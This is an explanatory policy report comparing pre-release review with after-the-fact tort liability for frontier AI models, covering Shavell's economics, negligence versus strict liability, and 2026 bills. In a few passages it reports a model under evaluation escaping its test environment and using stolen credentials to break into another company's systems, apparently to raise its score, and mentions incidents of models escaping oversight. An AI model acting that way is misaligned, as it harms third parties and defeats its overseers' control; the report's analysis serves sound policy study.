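# Pre-deployment review or liability after the fact: which better prevents harm from advanced AI models

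## Review before release and liability after harm: how each works

Pre-deployment review and liability are two ways to try to prevent harm from advanced AI models. In pre-deployment review, someone other than a model's builders examines the model before its release, sometimes with the power to block the release. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Courts enforce it only after the harm occurs, but a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason from the start of a project to prevent them.

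The models in this report are large general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on much of the text on the internet, then improve them with further training. The same model may answer medical questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts only a handful of companies leading this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Policy writers call these companies frontier developers. Deployment means making a model available for use. It includes internal deployment, where a company's own staff use the model, perhaps months before customers do.

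Many dangerous trades already face both review and liability. A restaurant must pass a fire inspection, and if it burns anyway, injured guests can sue. For AI, the mix is still unsettled. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, calls the advance regulation of these models "anemic". Until that changes, Ramakrishnan expects tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them, to govern the field largely by default.

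### The steps of a review

Review before release is usually modeled on drug approval. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, says that regulators in such systems must formally approve a new product before anyone may use it. Suppose a developer has built a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and the law requires approval for its release.

The developer first gives the reviewer access to the model and submits its own test results, a description of the safeguards, and a plan for who will get to use the model. The reviewer reads the file, runs tests that the developer did not choose, tries to get past the safeguards, and asks for whatever seems to be missing. The reviewer then approves the release, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. For this model, the conditions might require the developer to open it to vetted security firms first, keep logs, report any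 break-in that involves it, and return for a fresh review after a major change.

Review systems vary widely in how much the reviewer's decision binds the developer. Under licensing, the developer cannot legally release a model until the reviewer approves it. A reviewer without that power can advise the developer or publish an unflattering report, but the developer can release the model anyway. The timing of the review also matters, because a review that starts only when a company wants to sell a model does not cover the company's earlier internal use of it.

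Regulators can also approve a model in stages. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyzes a two-stage policy in an economic model. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the evidence to choose between public release and withdrawal. In the economic model, this policy reaches the best outcome for society, while a tax on expected harm does not, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers privately expect. The result depends heavily on a small trial revealing something about how the AI model will behave at full scale.

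Reviewers make errors in both directions. A wrongful approval passes something harmful, and a wrongful refusal stops or delays something beneficial.

### The steps of a lawsuit

A lawsuit needs an injury and someone willing to complain about it. In the 2023 article *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel imagines a lawyer named Jack who asks ChatGPT to compare American and European law on buying goods in good faith. The answer, which Sarel obtained from ChatGPT in January 2023, describes American law as protecting the good-faith buyer, but it does not protect buyers of stolen goods. Jack specialises in another field, so he misses the error and includes it in a brief. His client could then lose money.

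The client can now try to sue OpenAI in tort. Jack himself would have trouble suing, because OpenAI's terms of use at the time disclaimed liability and required users to cover claims by third parties, but the client never agreed to those terms. The client has to prove that OpenAI took too little care or that its product was defective, depending on the kind of liability. Sarel doubts that a court would find OpenAI owed any duty to a stranger whom the error reached only through Jack. The client must also show that the false statement more likely than not caused the loss, although Jack's failure to check it or a weak case to begin with might explain the loss just as well. If the client wins, the court sets damages, normally equal to the harm, and may add punitive damages beyond that to punish and deter, but the client can collect only if the defendant has the money.

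A failure at any of these points ends the case, so a developer that causes harm can be much less likely to have to pay for it. Parties often settle before judgment, but they bargain based on what they expect a court to do, so the same weaknesses in the case reduce the settlement.

American courts have begun to consider such claims. Ramakrishnan cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida ruled on motions to dismiss in 2025, and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which a family filed in California the same year. Each concerns the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot.

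### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

What a victim has to prove about the developer's conduct depends on the kind of liability.

A defendant is negligent only if it took less than reasonable care. According to Lawfare, a frontier developer already owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including in how it develops, stores and releases a model. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model learns from its own tests that the model will write working attacks on hospital software for anyone who asks, then releases it without the request filter that its competitors use. A hospital that loses its systems to such an attack would argue that a reasonable developer would have installed the filter.

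Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause no matter how much care they took. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, of which blasting is the standard example. If an AI agent working for one firm wiped another firm's records, and no test known at the time would have revealed the fault, the second firm would probably recover nothing under negligence law, but the developer would have to pay under strict liability. An essay in Noema argues that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause because people take risks more freely when someone else bears the cost.

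Under product liability, a maker owes damages for harm caused by a defective product. The Cato Institute's *Products Liability* gives the classic case of a Coke bottle that explodes in the hand of the person opening it. The maker is liable because a defect caused harm in ordinary use, but would owe nothing if a third party had shaken the bottle beforehand. An AI equivalent would be a medical app that gives ten times the correct dose when a parent asks about a child's medicine. A user who tricks the same app into explaining how to poison someone looks more like the person who shook the bottle.

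Product liability law fits AI models badly in some situations. Ramakrishnan's examples include storing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), releasing them openly, and deploying a model internally, where the company has sold nothing. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem by counting software and AI systems as products. Ramakrishnan prefers to build on negligence, and would let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would use different kinds of liability for different applications and harms. That seems sensible for a technology that gives legal advice and also operates machinery, but it leaves developers less sure of what liability they face.

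Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy* that prevention is more valuable when harm cannot be undone, as with a physical injury or an election that cannot be rerun, or when it happens too fast for anyone to respond. But prevention requires predicting the harm, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. Under preventive rules, developers pay for compliance at first and pass much of the cost on to customers, whereas under liability, victims bear the loss until they are compensated, if they ever are.

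### The question as readers posed it in 2023

Medical research has required advance review for decades. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve a study on people before it starts. A typical board has about a dozen members. Most are doctors or scientists, but at least one, often a member of the clergy, does no research. Researchers submit their plan and the consent form for participants, and the board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. People disagree about how much harm the boards have prevented and how large the downsides have been.

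That dispute reached the AI debate in 2023, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reviewed *From Oversight to Overkill*. Its author, Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer who once served on Stanford's IRB, argues that the boards now obstruct a great deal of low-risk research. One reader of the review asked why medicine needed special rules when courts already deal with people who injure others in dangerous sports and jobs. Another asked whether anyone could sue an IRB over the deaths that followed when it blocked a study.

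Alexander complained about IRBs but still defended something like them. Drugs that everyone reasonably thought safe sometimes turn out not to be, and when a patient dies, a jury cannot easily tell whether the doctor was careless or just unlucky. Board approval gives the doctor a standard to point to. If the boards were removed and the lawsuits stayed as they are, few people would dare to run a trial. On this account, IRBs exist partly because of liability, so it is hard to treat lawsuits as a replacement for them.

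Another reader wondered whether an IRB model might work for AI as part of a larger effort to slow the technology, since research institutions already know how to work under such boards. One more said a colleague was interested in "IRBs for AI" but had not investigated the idea. Alexander pointed out that researchers submit to IRBs mainly because federal funders, the Food and Drug Administration, journals and employers require it. An AI company that takes no federal money and publishes its own papers could ignore all of these. He did not know whether any branch of government could impose the boards regardless of funding. His objection is a reason not to copy the medical arrangement, but it is a much weaker argument against a statute that requires review directly.

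### Shavell's four considerations

Economists studied the general form of this question long before ChatGPT. The standard treatment, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1984), compares liability with rules that a public authority imposes in advance, of which pre-deployment review is one form. It names four considerations that favour one or the other.

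The first consideration is who knows more about the risk, since it makes sense to let that party choose the precautions. Liability leaves the choice to the company, which will weigh the cost of precautions against the damages it expects to pay, while review gives some of the choice to an outsider. Sarel thinks that for AI the developer usually knows more, including which precautions the system allows and what they would cost. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that a regulator that cannot tell risky companies from safe ones has to set a single standard, and the best it can do is to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little.

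An authority may also know things that companies do not, and Shavell extends the model to cover that case. For example, a reviewer who has tested five developers' models might recognise a fault that a sixth developer has never seen. Ramakrishnan worries that developers who fear lawsuits have a motive not to investigate the risks of their own models, or not to disclose them, and society currently relies on developers for much of what it knows about those risks.

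How well liability deters harm also depends on whether the company can pay. A company with $1 billion can lose no more in damages for a $50 billion harm than for a $1 billion one. Lawyers call an injurer who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof."

The injurer may also escape suit altogether. Shavell gives several reasons. A harm may be spread over so many people that none finds it worth suing. It may take years to appear, and by then the evidence may have deteriorated or the company may have closed. It may also be impossible to tell who caused the harm. Sarel sees most of these problems in chatbots, along with a newer one. Developers keep changing their models, so the version that did the damage may no longer exist in usable form by the time a case reaches court.

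The 1983 model combines a company's ability to pay and its chance of escaping suit in one expression. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if victims sue successfully only with probability *q*, and the company's assets are *y*, the company minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*). Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm, so it takes too little care.

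The last of the four is administrative cost, where liability has a built-in advantage. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, illustrates it with restaurants. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking for sprinklers costs $500, which a regulator would spend on every restaurant it inspects. Under liability, owners install sprinklers to avoid paying damages, so the risk of fire is 1%. A court checks only after a fire, so the expected cost of its check is 1% of $500, or $5 per restaurant.

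Shavell gets this result by assuming that courts and regulators never err and that injurers can always pay. He makes these assumptions to isolate the effect of timing, and does not present the result as a full verdict. The result probably matters less for frontier AI than for restaurants, because a few companies release a few leading models a year, and examining each model costs little compared with building it.

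Sarel applied all four considerations to ChatGPT and found that knowledge and administrative cost favoured liability, as did ability to pay if the developer was rich enough. Sarel found that the chance of escaping suit favoured regulation, unless lawmakers could make the threat of suit credible. Sarel was judging a 2023 chatbot, with Jack's brief as the main example, and deliberately set aside harms such as damage to the financial system as too remote. The same considerations could easily lead to a different conclusion for a model that can break into a hospital's computers. Looking at existing law in 1984, Shavell thought that societies broadly get the choice right, leaving everyday accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

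### A worked example

If the flaw-finding model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million harm without further safeguards, the expected harm is $5 million. A $2 million filter that cuts the chance to 1% would reduce the expected harm to $1 million. The filter is clearly worthwhile for society because it would prevent $4 million in expected harm, more than it costs.

Under strict liability, a developer that is certain to pay for any harm, and has enough money to do so, weighs the same costs and benefits as society and buys the filter. If victims manage to make the developer pay in only 40% of cases, the filter still prevents $4 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $1.6 million in expected damages, so the developer leaves it out.

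| Precaution | Total cost to society | Cost to a developer that always pays | Cost to a developer that pays 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| $2 million filter | $3 million | $3 million | $2.4 million |
| $6 million alternative | $7 million | $7 million | $6.4 million |

The filter saves the developer less than it costs if the chance of having to pay is below 50%. Under a negligence rule, this break-even point falls to 40%, because a developer that installs the filter has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the 1% risk that remains. At 40%, the filter would save the developer $2 million, which is exactly its price.

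A reviewer can make the filter a condition of release, regardless of the developer's odds in court. But the reviewer has to know about the filter. One who understands the model poorly might instead require a $6 million precaution with the same effect. Society would then spend $6 million to avoid $4 million of expected harm, which is $2 million worse than doing nothing. The developer could object that a cheaper filter works just as well, but it would say the same if the filter were useless, so a reviewer who cannot tell the difference has little reason to believe it.

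Shavell's point about administrative cost applies here too. The filter leaves society $2 million better off, so examining every such model is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2 million per model. A court would investigate negligence only in the 1% of cases that still end in harm, so each inquiry could cost up to $200 million before it cancelled the gain, provided that the threat of an inquiry had persuaded the developer to install the filter.

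Supporters of review and supporters of liability disagree mostly about which of these numbers to believe. They disagree about whether an outsider can find the danger in a model before release, and whether reviewers, who get the blame for wrongful approvals, come to demand the $6 million precaution every time. They also disagree about how close to certain a developer's liability is, and whether executives respond to the prospect of a lawsuit as the arithmetic assumes. The case for relying on damages would look quite different if the harm were $100 billion instead of $100 million, or if nobody could trace it to one model. Another dispute is whether a developer that has passed review should still have to pay when its model does harm. In Shavell's 1983 model, using both methods together is often better than using either alone, but many developers would like approval to count as a defence. Evidence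 from hospitals and universities may apply only partly to AI companies, which may know far more than their reviewers and have secrets to guard and competitors close behind.

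## The case for review before release

Supporters of reviewing models before release expect that some injuries from AI will be impossible to repair, and that others will continue for years while lawsuits move through the courts. They can make this case and still accept that lawsuits are useful.

### Why check first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this argument. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models pose an unusual problem because they can develop dangerous abilities nobody intended, because developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and because models spread. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.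 A court could not have recalled those copies, even if it had made Meta pay for any harm that followed.

This argument is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under a government order. Even then, someone building a weapon would keep any instructions the model had already given them.

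Another complaint about liability is that courts are slow, even for ordinary harms. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media and AI, mostly defends liability in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) but counts the pace of litigation as one of its gaps. OpenAI has estimated that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is about 2 million messages a week, while the lawsuits that connect chatbots to psychosis and suicide take years. Government institutes can measure how a model behaves, but they cannot attach conditions to its release or order a recall. Hilbert would therefore require authorisation before sale for some systems with serious consequences and leave the great majority to the courts.

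Hilbert's example of successful prevention is airport screening, which the United States made compulsory in 1973. Hijackings of American aircraft fell from dozens a year to almost none. Screening probably does not explain the whole decline, because the United States and Cuba also agreed that year to prosecute or return hijackers. A reviewer could have tested the model behind ChatGPT on simulated users in distress, but OpenAI learned how many real users were affected only after release. The ChatGPT figures therefore support a power to act quickly at any time at least as much as they support approval in advance.

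Supporters also want a rule because competition discourages companies from delaying a release on their own. Suppose two companies each have a model with a fault that would take a month to fix. If only one waits, it loses $200 million in sales to the other. If both wait, customers get the models a month late, but neither company loses sales to the other. Both might prefer that, but neither can make the other wait, and agreeing to delay could break antitrust law. Hilbert quotes a version of this worry, in which one developer pauses to add safeguards while the others carry on without them, from *Time*'s 2026 report on Anthropic's decision to drop its main safety pledge.

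A review that applies to all competing companies removes the penalty for waiting, and so would strict liability if it worked well. Competition is therefore a reason to prefer review over lawsuits only to the extent that damages are uncertain or late. That extent may be large, since a company can make sales this month while a judgment might take five years. Hilbert draws a different conclusion from the same pressure. If companies are going to release models to learn from their use, Hilbert would shift resources from prevention towards monitoring after release and quick compensation for anyone who is hurt.

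Supporters also point out that other dangerous products already need permission. *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way (Sexton, 2026), compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear power. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and regulators look for faults afterwards. Medicines and reactors are better examples, and Anderljung and colleagues add air travel and banking. But a drug company seeks approval to treat a particular disease, and reviewers can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has no single use to test in this way. The precedents show that people will accept a wait for a dangerous product, but they don't show how to examine a general-purpose model.

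In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for licensing only where evidence pointed to a risk of large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate, and they did not think the models of the day met that test. Sexton thinks the test is now met, at least for hacking, where the ability to do serious damage is no longer theoretical. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a similar case to Senate leaders in September, alongside groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. Citing the summer's incidents of AI models escaping human oversight, they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

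James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, disagrees. Lewis calls the risks hypothetical and thinks the greater danger is that the United States will obstruct its own AI industry. Lewis still wants some review, aimed at "no surprises", but would keep it voluntary.

### What a review law has to settle

People who support review can still disagree about what the law should say, including which models it should cover. Legislators often start with the computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The bill also sorts developers by size, and its outside assessments apply only to those that, over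 three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

Those numbers keep small companies out of the heaviest rules. But a developer must meet both financial thresholds to be covered, so one that spent $10 billion on a model and sold almost nothing would escape the outside assessments, however dangerous the model. The official in charge could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, which looks like a mistake if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Lewis would avoid numerical thresholds by having companies decide for themselves whether a model needs review and penalizing those that wrongly decide it does not.

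The law also has to specify who examines the models. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. It could consult classified information more easily than a private firm. But Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically, and supports funding of at least $100 million a year. Sexton also worries that an agency inside the executive branch would let a president block a model for reasons other than safety.

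The main alternative is an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private firm that the government licenses to examine developers. An IVO may be further from politics, but the developers pay it, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act takes away an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the bill also requires Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the verifiers are still independent of the AI industry. An IVO under these rules would have good reason to put every doubt in writing, including doubts not worth acting on.

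The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed framework, somewhat favors government testers over private ones. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right for now, since a verification market with five customers would be very small, and losing one of them could ruin a small verifier.

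Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. If reviewers have spent a month on a model and found nothing alarming, but have not finished, the developer has to wait because it has not yet shown that the model meets the standard. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, developers must submit to a CAISI evaluation, but they can release the model if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI misses it because it is short of staff, the shortage has the same effect as an approval. CAISI could not block the release even if it finished on time and found a serious danger.

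Putting the burden on developers gives them a reason to arrive with good evidence, but it gives the agency much less reason to hurry. Sexton notes that frontier models come out months apart, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years, and cites its June 2026 approval of a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. If an agency took two years to review a frontier model, the developer would have replaced the model before it was approved. A short deadline avoids this, but only a well-staffed agency can examine a model seriously in that time.

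A developer whose model is blocked also needs a way to object. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to expire after a set time and to be reversible where possible. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model by emergency order. The model stays off the market while the developer contests the order. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, describes a process in which a state or federal attorney general must first persuade a court to block the release. Going to court first protects developers better against a careless or political refusal, but it is a poor way to stop a model that might cause harm within days.

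Whether to cover internal use may be the most important of these choices. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation got out of its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems. OpenAI had switched off the model's safety filters to measure its raw ability, and the break-in was apparently a way to get a higher score. Hilbert reports that the campaign lasted four and a half days and that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. A licence that applied only to public release would not have covered this evaluation.

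Anderljung and colleagues recognised in 2023 that review before release can miss some risks, because thieves can steal a model before then and a company might never sell it, preferring to use it for its own inventions. They suggested a possible second licence for development, which would cover matters such as security against theft and a risk assessment before each large training run. Their precedents were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly in the United States, and the federal programme that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous germs and toxins.

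A development licence would involve officials much more in a company's daily work. The July FRONTIER Act takes a middle course. Its definition of deployment covers only outside customers, but large developers would have to publish and follow a procedure for deciding whether to use a model internally. ARI and its allies go further and want independent evaluation before a model is used either inside or outside the company.

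### The rules and bills in December 2026

American developers currently choose whether to submit a model for review. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough to run tests and warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, but it may not be enough to fix the problems the tests find. Sexton objects that a company can leave a voluntary system whenever it likes, and that the administration has already shown itself willing to stop a model by other means. Developers therefore risk refusal without having a procedure for finding out what would earn approval.

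Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Hiring an auditor is a much smaller step than getting permission to release a model.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would test the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the IVOs. Senator Adam Schiff of California announced the bill on December 3, 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues regard it as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves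 and should not repeat the mistake. He also liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. The last action listed for the July bill on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page is its referral to two House committees. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says developers would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks no later than the day they deploy it. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, or 0.6% of the revenue that puts a developer in the top tier. Sexton mainly criticizes the July bill for not requiring anyone, public or private, to decide before a release whether to block it.

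Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three main bills. The third, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

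Stan wrote in September that Senate negotiators wanted both a power to block releases and a legal duty of care, and that their draft would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

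The European Union regulates frontier models but does not require developers to get approval before release. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model after release. China's 2023 rules come closer to licensing. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules do not cover a company that builds a model but never offers it to the Chinese public.

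| Regime | Who examines the model | Can the developer release it without approval? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary framework | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Yes | In operation |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Yes, unless the government steps in | In House committees; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers under a Commerce Department regulator | No | Announced December 3 |
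| EU AI Act | The developer, under Commission supervision | Yes | In force |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | The provider, which then registers with the authorities | No, for covered public services | In force |

### Reviewing without an agreed standard

A common objection to review before release is that nobody has agreed what a safe model is, so reviewers would have no standard to apply. Supporters of review mostly accept that there is no agreed definition. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field lacked a thorough set of tests for dangerous abilities. They warned that making rules too early could lock in poor methods, and they wanted governments to invest in standards and expert staff before enforcing strict rules.

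The FRONTIER Act defines a standard of sorts, requiring a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, and the model contributes in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

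This test is hard to apply. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On the simplest reading, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion and it fails. No evaluation available today can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance of something that has never happened, so the result would depend on whose guess the reviewer accepted.

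The Washington Examiner piece treats the missing tests as a reason to license private verifiers, who would have to invent them. Under the July bill, a firm applying for a licence must submit its proposed tests and a plan for updating them, and it loses the licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. This may well produce better tests than a single agency would. But an official still has to judge whether each firm's plan is adequate, and there is no agreed standard for that either.

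Reviewers can usefully compare models without settling what "safe" means. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark on which scores for handling emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. A reviewer with these scores could reject a model that did far worse than products already on sale, or ask OpenAI why its newer model scored lower. This standard would rise as the best developers improved, without anyone having to set an ideal score.

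Comparison with earlier models doesn't help with the case that supporters of review worry about most, the first model that can do something new and dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues would ask whether access to the model makes a harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. If libraries already hold the recipe for a poison, a model that repeats it adds little. Answering that question still takes judgment, but it is narrower than whether a model is safe, and an expert in poisons can help answer it. Approval in stages would also limit the harm from a wrong answer, and Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first.

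Courts have the same difficulty, because a jury in a negligence case has no agreed standard of reasonable care to apply. An actual injury, and perhaps years of hindsight, make the question easier for the jury to answer, but only after people have been hurt.

The objection is strongest against a law that just tells an official to decide whether a model is safe to release. Sexton would have evaluators answer almost exactly that question, but concedes that their answer would be an assessment, not a scientific fact. Without a more definite test, a developer could hardly know what evidence to bring, and a court on appeal could hardly tell a cautious refusal from a political one. A law that sets specific conditions, such as protecting the weights against theft or using a filter that rivals already use, gives the developer and the court something to check. But such a law would miss any danger its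 drafters had not thought of, so some supporters will want to keep the broad power for emergencies.

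## The case for liability after harm

Supporters of liability think a developer that expects to pay for harm will look for dangers that no legislator or reviewer has thought of. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, makes part of this case in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), where it argues for one of its two model bills. It points out that frontier developers have exclusive control over their models' training data, design, testing and safety mechanisms. A developer that feared its model would break into strangers' computers could retrain it, keep it away from passwords, sell it only to vetted customers, or delay the release. A reviewer could require any of these steps, but would first have to think of it and learn enough about the model to know it would work.

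Liability also covers decisions that reviewers never see, such as how securely to test a model. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), discusses OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, an AI software company. A developer that had to pay for such a break-in would have a reason to seal its next test environment better, even if no rule required it.

Under liability, companies can release harmless models without waiting for permission. Suppose that a review takes two months and that one model in twenty would do damage. If every model needs approval, customers wait two months for each of the twenty. Under liability they don't have to wait, and only one model leads to a lawsuit. This is a good trade if the damage is a wiped database that the developer can pay to restore, but not if it is an epidemic.

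Review also does not compensate people harmed by a model that passes. Even if a reviewer catches nine dangerous models out of ten, the victims of the tenth bear their own losses unless they can sue someone. One of Sexton's worries about review is that a president might pressure the agency responsible, and lawsuits do not depend on such an agency.

The Trump administration has taken up part of this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks say existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled under existing law whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell models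 to do.

The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer system without being told to. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

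### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil, who teaches at the University of Houston, argues for strict liability in a 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can profit from a dangerous model while strangers bear much of the risk. Weil argues that making the developer pay for all the harm its model causes would force it to count that risk as a cost. Weil doubts that negligence law can do this, because a court in a negligence case asks whether the developer took reasonable care.

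The victim normally points to a precaution the defendant skipped. Under a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, skipping it was negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would have prevented and *L* the size of the loss. When a driver hits a cyclist, the court asks about speed, brakes and phone use, but not whether the trip was worth making. This omission matters little for driving, since careful drivers are fairly safe.

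Weil thinks the gap matters much more for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably do what its developer intends. A developer might take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. A court looking for a skipped precaution would then probably never examine the decision that most needed scrutiny, which was whether to build or release the model at all.

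Suppose a developer has taken every precaution that negligence law requires, and a 2% chance of $4 billion in damage remains. The expected damage is $80 million, and the developer expects to earn $50 million from the release. Under negligence, it owes nothing if the damage occurs, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, if it can pay for the damage, it expects to lose $30 million by releasing the model, so it will wait until it can reduce the risk or earn more.

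Strict liability also rewards developers for inventing new precautions. If a new training method would halve the remaining risk, a strictly liable developer would save $40 million in expected damages by inventing it. Under negligence, the developer would save nothing, because no court would hold it liable for failing to use a method that didn't exist.

Ramakrishnan worries that developers who fear lawsuits may prefer not to investigate their own models. Strict liability should also reduce this problem. In a negligence case, an alarming test result helps prove that the developer knew of the danger. A strictly liable developer has to pay whether it knew or not, so it has more to gain from running the test and fixing what it finds.

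American courts could impose strict liability themselves by adding frontier AI to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Under the usual test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models is uncommon, even if using them is not. But judges rarely add to the list, so legislatures would probably have to act.

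The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would do this for state courts by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Weil would add compulsory insurance and broader punitive damages to address harms too large for a developer to pay for.

### The reply from supporters of negligence

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between strict liability and liability for failing to take reasonable precautions as a core dispute. One argument for the second rule is that developers collect only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose the model in the example would be worth $200 million to its users beyond what they paid for it. Including the developer's $50 million profit, society would gain $250 million and expect to lose $80 million, for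 a net benefit of $170 million. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $30 million, so it would not release the model. If the users gained only $10 million, the release would cost society $20 million, and strict liability would lead to the better decision.

Supporters of strict liability can answer that a government should reward useful models directly, instead of excusing their makers from paying for accidents. That is right in principle, but neither of the Future of Life Institute's bills includes such a reward.

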